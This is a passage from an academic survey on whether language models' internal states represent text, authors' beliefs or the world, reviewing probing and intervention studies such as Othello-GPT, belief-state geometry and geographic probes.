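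He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal states. The probe identified the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which may be close to the best possible. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, an O-type author will produce five statements from the same set one time in 16, and so look like an A-type or B-type author. Since a third of the authors are O-type, even the best guesser will be wrong about one time in 48, or 2%.

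Andreas also intervened on the network, deliberately changing its internal state to see how the output would change. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. So the state affected what the network wrote, as well as being readable by a probe.

But the authors in this experiment are just sets of sentences. "The author is A-type" and "the rest of the article comes from the first set" describe the same situation, so the experiment cannot show that the state is about a person's beliefs rather than a pattern of text.

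Andreas discusses a case with real writers, from work by Alec Radford and colleagues, that separates the two a little better. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing its value made the network write praise or complaints. The unit seems to be about the writer's attitude. But a company may pay someone to praise a kettle they hate, and the review will still continue with praise. A state that favours praise is then useful for predicting the text, but it is false if it is about what the writer thinks rather than what the writer means to express.

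A state that favours "Canberra" could therefore have any of several contents, ranging from ones about the text to ones about the world. In each case below, "Canberra" does come next, so the state helps the model predict correctly.

| What the state represents | When it would be false but still help |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" comes next | Never |
| The writer intends to name Canberra | The writer meant "Sydney", but an editor changed it to "Canberra" |
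| The writer believes that Canberra is the capital | The writer believes it is Sydney but gives the answer the teacher wants |
| Canberra is the capital | The capital has moved and the writer has not heard |

The contents lower in the table are less closely connected to any one word, but they can explain successful predictions in more kinds of text. A writer's intention to name Canberra explains one word, while her belief that Canberra is Australia's capital may explain her word choices throughout a document. The fact that it is the capital helps to explain what thousands of strangers write. Success semantics has no rule for weighing a close connection with one prediction against a looser connection with many.

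The author-directed reading is also incomplete because, as Andreas acknowledges, automatic processes produce some of the text in real corpora. A weather station's log has no writer with beliefs about the temperature, so a state that helps to predict the log cannot be about a writer's beliefs, though it could still be about the temperature.

Andreas does not think that the model itself believes what its writers believe. If people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given statement. A state that is active on a chat page may represent the writer as thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the writer knows that it isn't, the state is false, but the model is not mistaken about Australia, just as a novelist is not mistaken when a character is. On this reading, the state can be true or false without the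 model having an opinion. Andreas is also cautious about the evidence, since the experiments he discusses concern narrow aspects of what writers believe and want.

### Content that does not depend on success

On some theories, a state's content comes from something other than training. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer worries about grounding by appealing to conceptual roles, where what a state means depends on its relations to other states. A state might count as the concept of a capital city because it leads to states about parliaments and embassies, whatever the training program rewarded.

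Experiments on colour suggest that language models have relations of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 examples pairing names for reds with the numbers computers use to display them. GPT-3 could then produce suitable numbers for blues, although it had been trained only on text. The relations among its internal states for colours seem to resemble those among the colours.

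The relations among a system's states may not settle what those states refer to. On a compass, for example, north is opposite south, and east comes next after north as one turns clockwise. If we swap north with south and east with west, both relations stay the same. A system's states could therefore have exactly the right relations to one another while nothing determines which of them is about north. Unless something does, a state that represents a town as north of a river has no definite truth condition. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that relations alone may not be enough and suggest combining them with other conditions. Williams adds that a match between a model's states and real colours could be a side effect, because the ways people use colour words already reflect the relations among colours.

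Public language is a more direct route to reference. Jumbly Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts, because words get their meanings from a language that already exists. He draws on Gareth Evans's account of names. Some people know Canberra and keep its name in use for the city, while others have only picked up the name but still refer to the city when they use it. If a language model can join this practice, the word "Canberra" in its output refers to Canberra.

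Philosophers who think a model's words refer disagree about why. Steffen Koch holds that they refer through chains of communication leading back to the people who wrote the training data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this explanation and relies on the intentions of the programmers, who designed the system to give true and relevant answers. The second explanation could hold for a chatbot but is hard to apply to a base model, which its makers have so far trained only to continue text.

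On any of these accounts, success in prediction no longer coincides with truth. If a base model continues a chat page about Australia's capital with "Sydney", it may have made an excellent prediction, but the sentence is false because of what "Sydney" and "capital" mean in English. During pretraining, the model only assigns probabilities, such as 0.6 to "Sydney" and 0.4 to "Canberra", without producing a sentence. The public meanings of these words do not turn the probabilities into a statement about Australia.

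*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to extend this kind of borrowed reference to the model's internal states. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes their language, which in turn shapes the training data and so the model's internal states. If those states refer to anything, they do so because of how people used the words. This account fits a state that stands for the name "Canberra" better than one that helps predict "Canberra" in one context and "three" in another. The second state doesn't correspond to any single word, so it can't inherit a word's meaning, and its content has to come from what it does inside the model.

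## Mathematical results and experiments on text with a known source

Researchers can invent a source of text, decide every fact and every author's habits in advance, and calculate what an accurate predictor has to keep track of. They can also train a network on the invented text and look for those quantities in its internal states. With a large real corpus, nobody can list the beliefs of everyone who wrote it or check which were true.

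### Two kinds of author

Suppose a fact is A or B with equal odds, and a document consists of one-letter statements about it by different authors. Eighty per cent of authors are reliable and always write the correct letter. The other 20% write A or B at random. If the fact is A, an author writes "A" with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the fact is B, only random authors ever write "A", so the probability is 0.1.

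After one author has written "A", the probability that the fact is A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the probability that the next author also writes "A" is

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82.

The best model gives "A" a probability of 0.82 here and has an average loss of 0.47 nats. A model that treated the fact as settled would give "A" a probability of 0.9 and have an average loss of 0.50 nats. If the second author also writes "A", the probability that the fact is A rises to about 0.988, and the probability of another "A" rises to 0.89. If the second author writes "B", both probabilities return to 0.5.

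If *q* is the probability that the fact is A, the best probability for "A" is 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Anyone who knows the authors' habits can calculate from an output of 0.82 that *q* is 0.9. So an accurate predictor's output has to vary with the probability of a fact, although the loss depends only on letters.

But *q* depends only on how many more times "A" has occurred in the document than "B". A lead of one gives 0.9, and a lead of two gives 0.988. A model could keep this tally and convert it directly into a probability for the next letter. Its predictions would be the same whether we described its internal state as a tally of letters or as a probability about the fact.

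### The reversed world

In a second world, the fact is reversed, so that it is B wherever it was A, and the 80% of writers who always wrote the correct letter now always write the wrong one. The random writers do not change. Every document has the same probability in both worlds, so they cannot be distinguished by prediction.

The 80% might write the wrong letter because they are mistaken or because they are lying. In each of these worlds, they write "A":

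| World | The fact | What the 80% believe |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable authors | A | A |
| Mistaken authors | B | A |
| Lying authors | B | B |

A state that favours "A" is equally useful in all three worlds. If it represents the fact as being A, it is true only in the world with reliable authors. If it represents the 80% of authors as believing A, it is true if they are reliable or mistaken, but not if they are lying.

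A defender of the world-directed reading can reply that content depends on a model's surroundings as well as on what is inside it. When the authors are reliable, a prediction of "A" succeeds 90% of the time if the fact is A and 10% of the time if it is B. In the reversed worlds, these percentages are swapped. If a state's truth condition is whatever makes success more likely, the same state could represent the fact as A in a reliable world and as B in a reversed one.

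This reply is consistent, but it gives opposite contents to identical models trained on identical text, and examining the models or the text could not show which content a model had. It also implies, oddly, that in the world with mistaken authors the state that favours "A" would be true, because the fact is B, even though the state only helps to predict a mistake.

The errors in the reversed world are complete, so they leave no inconsistencies for a model to use. Real text is unlikely to be wrong so thoroughly. If people were mistaken about a country's capital but right about where its parliament meets and where the embassies are, their statements would fit together badly, and a model could use the misfit to improve its predictions.

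### Recovering entailment from probabilities

Text may determine how the truth of one sentence depends on the truth of another, even if it does not determine which sentences are true. A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if *y* is true in every situation where *x* is true. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which. Their ideal language model gives every text exactly the probability that the speakers produce it.

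The simplest version of the theorem assumes that speakers choose at random, with equal odds, among the sentences they believe. In that case, *x* entails *y* if and only if the text "*x* *y*" is exactly as probable as the text "*x* *x*".

For example, suppose that a biscuit tin is equally likely to be empty, half full or full, and that the language has only three sentences: "The tin is empty", "The tin has biscuits in it" and "The tin is full". A speaker who has just written "The tin is full" must believe it, so she next either repeats herself or writes "The tin has biscuits in it", each with a probability of 1/2. The probabilities are equal because being full entails having biscuits. A speaker who has just written "The tin has biscuits in it" probably has a half-full tin, about which she can write nothing else. She repeats herself with a probability of 5/6 and writes "The tin is full" with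 a probability of only 1/6, so having biscuits does not entail being full.

Real speakers rarely choose sentences at random. A more general theorem covers speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells a listener against the cost of producing it, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. If a full stop marks the end of a text, *x* entails *y* if and only if

p(*x* *y*) / p(*x* .) = p(*y* *y*) / p(*y* .).

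Each side is the ratio of the probability of adding *y* to the probability of stopping. If *x* entails *y*, adding *y* after *x* tells the listener nothing new, and neither does repeating *y*. Both ratios therefore depend only on the effort of saying *y*, so they are equal.

As Merrill and colleagues point out, the proof assumes only that writers write what they believe, so the test would still work on a corpus full of sincere mistakes. The situations in the proof are the writers' belief states, which suits the author-directed reading better than the world-directed one.

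Lying affects the test more. Suppose that the speakers chose at random among the sentences they believed to be *false*. A liar writes "The tin has biscuits in it" only if she believes the tin is empty, and then she also believes that "The tin is full" is false. So she is as likely to write the second sentence next as to repeat the first. By the test, having biscuits then entails being full. The test would reverse every entailment for such speakers. The theorem therefore depends on an assumption about how speech relates to belief, which has to be made before looking at the probabilities.

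The test would also be hard to apply. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a corpus of about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, would be enough to test four-word sentences by counting. Ten-word sentences would need about 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences too rare to count, but the test uses the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. People seldom do this, so a model can estimate that probability badly with almost no effect on its loss.

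The test partly worked in a small simulation with three situations, seven sentences and up to 10 million texts. A simple model predicted each sentence from the previous two, and it came closer to equality for pairs in which one sentence entailed the other than for pairs without an entailment.

### Belief states in transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "belief state" for the probabilities of the source's possible hidden states, given the text so far. In the example with two kinds of author, the 0.9 probability that the fact is A is part of the belief state. The term describes what an ideal observer would calculate, and does not imply that a network has beliefs in the philosopher's sense.

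Their sources are hidden Markov models. At each step, such a source is in one of several hidden states, produces a token and moves to another hidden state or stays where it is, all with fixed probabilities. After a token *x*, the new belief state is

η′ = η*T*ₓ / (the sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ),

where η is the old list of probabilities and *T*ₓ is a table of the chances of producing *x* while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The authors' fact is a hidden state that never changes. If the first author writes "A", the list (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.45, 0.05), and dividing by the sum gives (0.9, 0.1).

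One source had three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the tokens alone. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its last layer to the correct belief states, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and collapsed when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the contexts.

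For this source, different belief states have different next-token probabilities, so the network might have had the pattern only because it needed to produce the right output. Another source avoids this problem by repeatedly producing two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. If an observer knows where the cycle begins, the first bit doesn't change the probabilities for the second, but it affects those for the third. An observer who doesn't know must also work out the position in the cycle, which gives 36 belief states in all.

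Here the distances between the network's states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The information was split across several layers.

The network therefore had different states for some contexts with the same next-token probabilities. This counts against a narrow corpus-directed reading, on which the states are only about the next token, but not against a broader one, on which they are about the rest of the text. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same text. They expect a network to have the belief states of the smallest one. Two of those states differ only if they give different probabilities to some continuation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a formula for computing the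 probability of any continuation from such a belief state. One can describe the state completely by what it implies about future text, without mentioning the source.

A network can predict accurately without having belief states in this form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand. It solves the task with the three bits, but no linear map recovers the belief states from it. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether changing the states would change the predictions.

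Later papers have looked for belief states in more complicated settings. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers text that two interacting agents produce together. It proves that if an observer's probabilities for the two agents' hidden states start out independent, they stay independent, so a network can store them separately. The transformers in its experiments had separate states for the two agents. This is a step towards the author-directed reading, although each agent is only a set of probabilities for what to do next.

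*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the search to large models given the output of a hidden Markov model as context. With ordinary text, nobody knows the correct belief states, so researchers have to look for their characteristic shape. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this in large pretrained models and found one candidate for which both prediction and intervention supported the interpretation.

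### Othello and a robot on a grid

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares where players placed discs, so to predict which moves can come next, a network has to work out the colours or find some substitute for them.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not memorised the games.

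They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal states. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe had not simply worked out the board from the list of moves.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its internal states until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves that it predicted and legal moves that it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors per case without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06, which a list of familiar games could not explain.

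Linear probes for black, white and empty squares did badly, with error rates above 20%. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, and the two swap colours every turn.

The reversed world would lead us to expect this. If white always moved first and the four starting discs swapped colours, every record would be the same. The training text therefore couldn't lead a network to represent a disc as black rather than white, but it does contain evidence about which discs belong to the same player.

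A computer generated Othello-GPT's training games, so there was also no separate board that the record could fail to match. In a real tournament, a scorekeeper might write down the wrong square, and the record would then imply a different position from the one on the table.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model with 350 million weights on 500,000 programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training text contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program of six to ten commands that turns each starting grid into its result. It did not include the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

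Probes could partly recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step of the program that the model was writing. A small nonlinear probe scored 79.1% for the current step. But the model's states might have held only a list of the commands so far, which the probe had learned to run itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant and trained new probes to read the new positions from the same states. If the states held only a list, the new probes should have done equally well. When "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, the score fell slightly, to 76.7%. When "turn right" meant "move forward" and all the other commands changed too, it fell to 66.7%.

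This control shows that the states fit the real meanings of the commands better than the alternatives, although the first difference is small. It works because the training text includes grids, which would no longer match the programs if only the commands changed meaning. But if "turn right" meant "turn left", the symbols for east and west swapped meanings, and everyone read each row of a grid from right to left, the training text would be the same. A model can therefore learn from the text how commands relate to grids, but not which direction is left.

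### Orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict well without any state representing the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The model's predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

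The orbits were generated using Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict these forces, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions, and it found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force did not depend on distance and was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses.

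Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the failure to representing positions as tokens. The tokens for neighbouring intervals start out unrelated, and the original model had learned only roughly which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with some random noise, so the networks predicted numbers instead of tokens. They also varied how many past positions each network could use.

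A network given only the planet's last two positions developed states from which a linear probe could read the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. For a network given 100 positions, the R² was only about 0.9 for the force but about 0.998 for the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit. This network also predicted more accurately. It could continue the ellipse, as Kepler might have done, without calculating any force.

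Success at prediction therefore did not favour the deeper law. But the states could still be about the planet rather than about tokens or numbers, even though none of them represents force, because the shape of an orbit is as much a fact about the planet as the force on it. Someone who takes the states to be about the world still has to work out which facts they represent, and the answer can depend on how much of the past the network can use.

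Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples and checked whether they gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one. The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When one network learned to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

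This result need not conflict with those for Othello-GPT, because the experiments measure different things. Li and colleagues changed the states that a network used for the task it was trained on, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network could learn after that training. If content comes from success in prediction, the intervention is better evidence of what the states are about. But the result from Vafa and colleagues makes it less clear that the states are about the whole board and not just the parts that affect which moves can follow.

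### Text with errors built in

All the Othello games were legal, all the programs behaved as their texts described, and all the orbits obeyed Newton's law. In such data, a state about the source and a state about the text lead to the same predictions. Interventions can show that a network uses a state, but they cannot show which of the two the state is about when the text is never wrong about its source.

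Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, put errors into their training text. Each text made two statements, such as the capital of one country and the nationality of one politician. With a probability of ρ, both statements were correct. Otherwise, both gave a random answer. A network that can detect an error in the first statement can therefore lower its confidence in the usual answer to the second. If there are many possible answers, this reduces the average loss on the second answer by

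−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The saving is 0.69 nats if half the texts are correct, but only about 0.06 if 99% are.

Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer network to learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. With 512 subjects, 512 possible answers and 99% correct texts, the network learned the usual answers within 1,000 training steps, but it was still as confident of the usual answer after a false statement as after a true one. At around 7,500 steps, a linear probe could suddenly separate true first statements from false ones, and at about the same time the network became less confident after false ones. The same thing happened with 99.9% correct texts, but not when every text was correct.

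Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that errors cluster in real text too. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is weak, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumours would count as having two false events.

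The experiment also does not separate truth from frequency, since the true answer was always the most common one. If 99% of the texts had named Sydney as Australia's capital, the network would have learned to treat "Canberra" as the error. The state might therefore represent the statement as true, as the most common one, or as written by a careful author, and all three would lead to the same predictions.

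In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) made true and false answers equally common by including each of 5,000 mathematical problems twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A network that matched these frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

When the errors were random, a network with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible errors. Smaller networks showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors for each type of problem all followed one false rule, the correct solution received about 49%. Networks with 400 million to 3 billion weights gave similar results on new problems, with about 55% to 57% for random errors and about 50% for a consistent false rule.

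The correct solutions had an advantage only when the errors were hard to predict. Making the false rule longer did not increase the preference for correct solutions, which counts against Krestnikov's earlier suspicion that networks favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description. Making the errors more predictable did reduce that preference. When one visible digit determined which of ten errors appeared, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%, although it still received more probability than the error that the rule selected. Krestnikov has no explanation for one exception, a separate set of problems in which a single consistent rule that made only the first multiplication wrong left the correct solution with 56%.

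When half the solutions in a corpus follow the right rule and half follow a consistent wrong one, the corpus nearly combines the original world with the reversed one. Both rules are regular, and nothing else in the text depends on which is right. The network's preference for correct solutions over random errors is therefore better evidence that it favours regularity than that it favours truth.

To separate the facts from what most authors believe, a corpus would need some text that depends on the facts even where most authors are wrong, such as the walkers' altimeter readings that disagree with the atlas. Researchers could invent a few thousand mountains, have most authors copy the wrong height for some of them, and add altimeter readings that vary with the real heights. If a network used one state to predict the authors' figures and another to predict the altimeter readings, changing each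 state separately would show which predictions depended on it. The state used to predict the altimeter readings could not then be about the authors' beliefs, but someone who thinks the network's states are about the corpus could still say that this one was about what altimeter readings look like in print.

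## Experiments on pretrained models where common text and truth differ

Researchers can change an existing model's internal states after pretraining, though they cannot add altimeter readings to the trillions of words it has already learned from. Williams proposes using changes to the internal states to find out whether those states match the facts or the usual ways of writing about them.

### Williams's test

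A model's states for "Poland" and "Warsaw" may be related in the same way as its states for "France" and "Paris". This pattern would match both which city is each country's capital and which names people tend to write together. A test can separate these by using countries whose capital is not the city people mention most. Williams suspects that Australia and Nigeria are such countries.

An experimenter would shift the states in one layer to match the real capitals more closely and measure how well the model predicts text. She would then undo this change, shift the states towards the common word pairs instead, and measure again. If the shift towards the real capitals improves prediction more, the model's success depends on its match with the capitals. She could also weaken each match in turn, since weakening the one the model relies on should reduce prediction accuracy more.

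The result could depend on which sentences she uses. Suppose 60% of the sentences that name Australia's capital outright name Sydney, but 90% of the sentences about where its parliament meets name Canberra. Suppose also that the shift towards the real capital makes the model give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2 in both kinds of sentence, and that the shift towards the common mistake does the reverse. The table gives the average losses in nats.

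| Sentences used | After the shift towards Canberra | After the shift towards Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the capital | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Sentences about the parliament | 0.36 | 1.47 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.71 | 1.12 |

The test would favour the mistake if it used only sentences that name the capital, but it would favour the fact if it also included sentences about the parliament. People write "Canberra" in sentences about the parliament because they know that it meets there, so even then the model's state might be about what people know rather than about Australia.

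Counting which names occur together also tests only a weak version of the corpus-directed reading, on which the model's states are about text. People may mention Sydney often because it is large, without thinking it is the capital. A state that recorded only which names occur together would therefore predict sentences about capitals badly and fail the test. But a state that recorded which name usually follows "the capital of Australia is" could pass, and it would still be about text.

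Nobody seems to have published an experiment that makes both shifts and compares them, but several studies have done part of this, mostly with places.

### Reading places and dates from internal states

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave pretrained Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world. They trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the model's state at the end of its name. For the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on places it had not seen in training. A similar probe for the years in which historical figures died reached 0.84. For places within New York City, most of them obscure, the figure was only 0.36. (Williams writes that Gurnee and Tegmark trained the models themselves on a tailored dataset. They trained only the probes on it, so the models' states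 came from ordinary pretraining.)

A probe can do well here even if the model records only which country a place is in, because the probe can learn where each country lies from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out all the places in one country, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing country. They measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a town's true position than it put the town itself. Guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the share from 7% to 16%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents position and not just countries.

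Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the main test without a language model. He used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers calculated from the words that occur near each word in a corpus. The vector for a name of several words is the average of the vectors for those words, so word order has no effect and places that share a name get the same vector. He also used vectors for Wikipedia articles, which do distinguish between such places. The table gives his results for the places and people that have an article vector.

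| What the probe read | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| States of Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| States of Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The word vectors correlate with geography for reasons that have nothing to do with maps. Names of eastern places tend to have vectors like those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places have vectors closer to those of American universities. These correlations are enough to sort places into countries well, which is nearly all that a high R² requires. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for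 longitude. Llama-2's states order places within a country better than the word vectors do, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude against 0.06, but this adds little to the overall R². When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than guessing the average position every time.

Barenholtz concludes that reading a property from a model's states cannot show whether they represent the world or associations between words. He doesn't conclude that models fail to represent the world. His figures give some evidence against the crudest corpus-directed interpretation, because the positions read from Llama-2's states are usually much closer to the true ones than those read from the article vectors. But many texts state where a place is, and positions read from a state that recorded those sentences would be just as accurate.

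The author-directed reading also remains possible. Many people think Rome is south of New York, although it is slightly further north. A model state that put Rome to the south would match their belief rather than the map, but an average over tens of thousands of places would hide the error.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such patterns form at all. They start from an assumption about text. If *i* and *j* are two words for times or places, the probability that they occur near each other is

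p(*i*, *j*) = p(*i*) p(*j*) *C*(distance between *i* and *j*),

where *C* depends only on how far apart the times or places are. Allowing for how common each name is, "April" would occur with "June" as often as "October" does with "December". From this assumption they prove that the word vectors for the twelve months lie on a loop, and that those for years lie on an open curve from which a linear probe can read the date. The internal states of large language models closely match the predicted shapes.

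The loop does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues took a table of which words occur together in English Wikipedia and deleted every entry for a pair of months. Vectors calculated from the remaining entries still put the months in a circle in the right order, because the time of year affects many other words. For example, people write "ski" more often near "December" than near "August". When there are many such seasonal words, the 144 missing entries have little effect.

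The corpus-directed reading most needed a general account of how word statistics could produce a map or a calendar inside a model, and this result provides one. It also supports the world-directed reading, because the account relies on the seasons to explain why so many words follow one pattern. Since the calendar in the text matches the real one, the experiment doesn't settle which reading is right.

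### Changing what a state records about a place

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single units whose activity varied with place or date. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2, they fixed the activity of one date unit at different values while the model completed prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value changed which decade the model gave the highest probability.

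They also set the activity of single units to zero and recorded where the log loss on Wikipedia articles rose most. For one place unit, the largest rise was 1.97 nats, on the word "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. This cut the word's probability to about a seventh of what it had been. For another, nearly all the largest rises were in text about climate, including a rise of 1.85 nats on the climate code "Am" in a sentence on the town of Goroka.

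These effects bear directly on success semantics because they are changes in the model's own measure of success. They show that the units help predict more than one word, so their content is unlikely to be that "Europe" or "Am" comes next. But the sentence about Goroka had already described the climate as "tropical monsoon", which is what "Am" stands for, so the unit may have linked a phrase with its code. Gurnee and Tegmark also list only the ten worst cases for each unit, and a few of these have no obvious connection with place. In all the cases that do, the article was accurate.

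Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to Williams's test. They had GPT-Neo, a pretrained model with 1.3 billion weights, complete sentences saying that a city "is located in the country of". They trained a probe to read each city's coordinates from the model's state for that city, then adjusted the state in 80 small steps to move the probe's reading either towards the city's true position or away from it.

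Moving the states away from the true positions reduced the share of correct countries by about 50 percentage points, to almost nothing, while moving them towards the true positions raised it by only 0.2 points. The share of cases in which the right country was among the model's five most probable tokens fell by 70 points after the first change and rose by 0.35 points after the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already about as good as it could be, so better coordinates could improve it very little.

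Williams objects that Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the true country, although pretraining rewards GPT-Neo for giving high probability to whatever people write. Williams also objects that they changed only the match with real geography. To show that the model relies on this match, they would have to compare it with others, such as a match with the words that usually occur together.

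The scoring probably made little difference here, since most people who write that a city is in some country name the right one. This is a weakness of the experiment, because cases where truth and common text agree cannot show which of them a state is about. Chen and colleagues also do not report how a random shift of the same size would have affected the completions. A large enough shift in any direction may make a state unusable by the later layers. In a separate task, where a classifier had to name a city's country from the last layer, random changes had no effect, so the direction of the shift did seem to matter there.

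An experimenter could use Barenholtz's vectors to turn this design into a version of Williams's test. A probe on the article vectors estimates each place's position from associations between words, and for half the places the estimate is more than 2,400 km from the true position. The experimenter could move a model's state towards the true position, towards the estimated one, or by the same distance in a random direction, and compare the log loss on ordinary text about the place. If the loss were lowest for the true position, that would count against the view that the states record simple associations. To rule out that the states record what writers believe, she would also need places that most writers locate wrongly.

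### From countries to capitals

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports the experiment most like Williams's own example. The researchers gave GPT-2 Medium, a small pretrained model with 24 layers, a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They converted the state at each layer into token probabilities to see the model's provisional answer, which was "Poland" up to layer 18. At layer 19 the network added a list of numbers to the state, and the answer became "Warsaw".

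Merullo and colleagues then used this list in a different text, which repeated the words "table mug free China" and contained nothing about capitals. The model now favoured "Beijing". Over all the countries they tried, the right capital rose on average from about tenth place to third in the model's ranking, and came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the change had no real effect. Usually the country's own name stayed on top, though sometimes the model gave another city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

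One list of numbers works for many countries and in meaningless text, so it can't come from a single memorised sentence. The corpus-directed reading therefore needs a more general content than "'Warsaw' comes next". The list might lead from a country to its capital, or to the city whose name people most often write with the country's. Poland and China do little to distinguish these possibilities, and although Australia and Nigeria would, the published percentages combine all countries.

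Merullo and colleagues suspect that the failures come from countries that the training text seldom mentions, so the model never learned to link them strongly with their capitals. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) supports the general idea. It finds that a model is more likely to represent a relation, such as the one between France and Paris, in a simple linear form if the two names often occur together in the training text, and that this holds throughout pretraining.

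Frequency can explain how a system came to have a state without being what the state is about. People also remember the capitals they have read about most often, and nobody thinks their beliefs are about their reading. So the effect of frequency on the model's states doesn't show that they are about how often names occur together. If a model linked Australia with Sydney in every kind of sentence, including those about the Australian parliament, that would be evidence that its states are about frequency.

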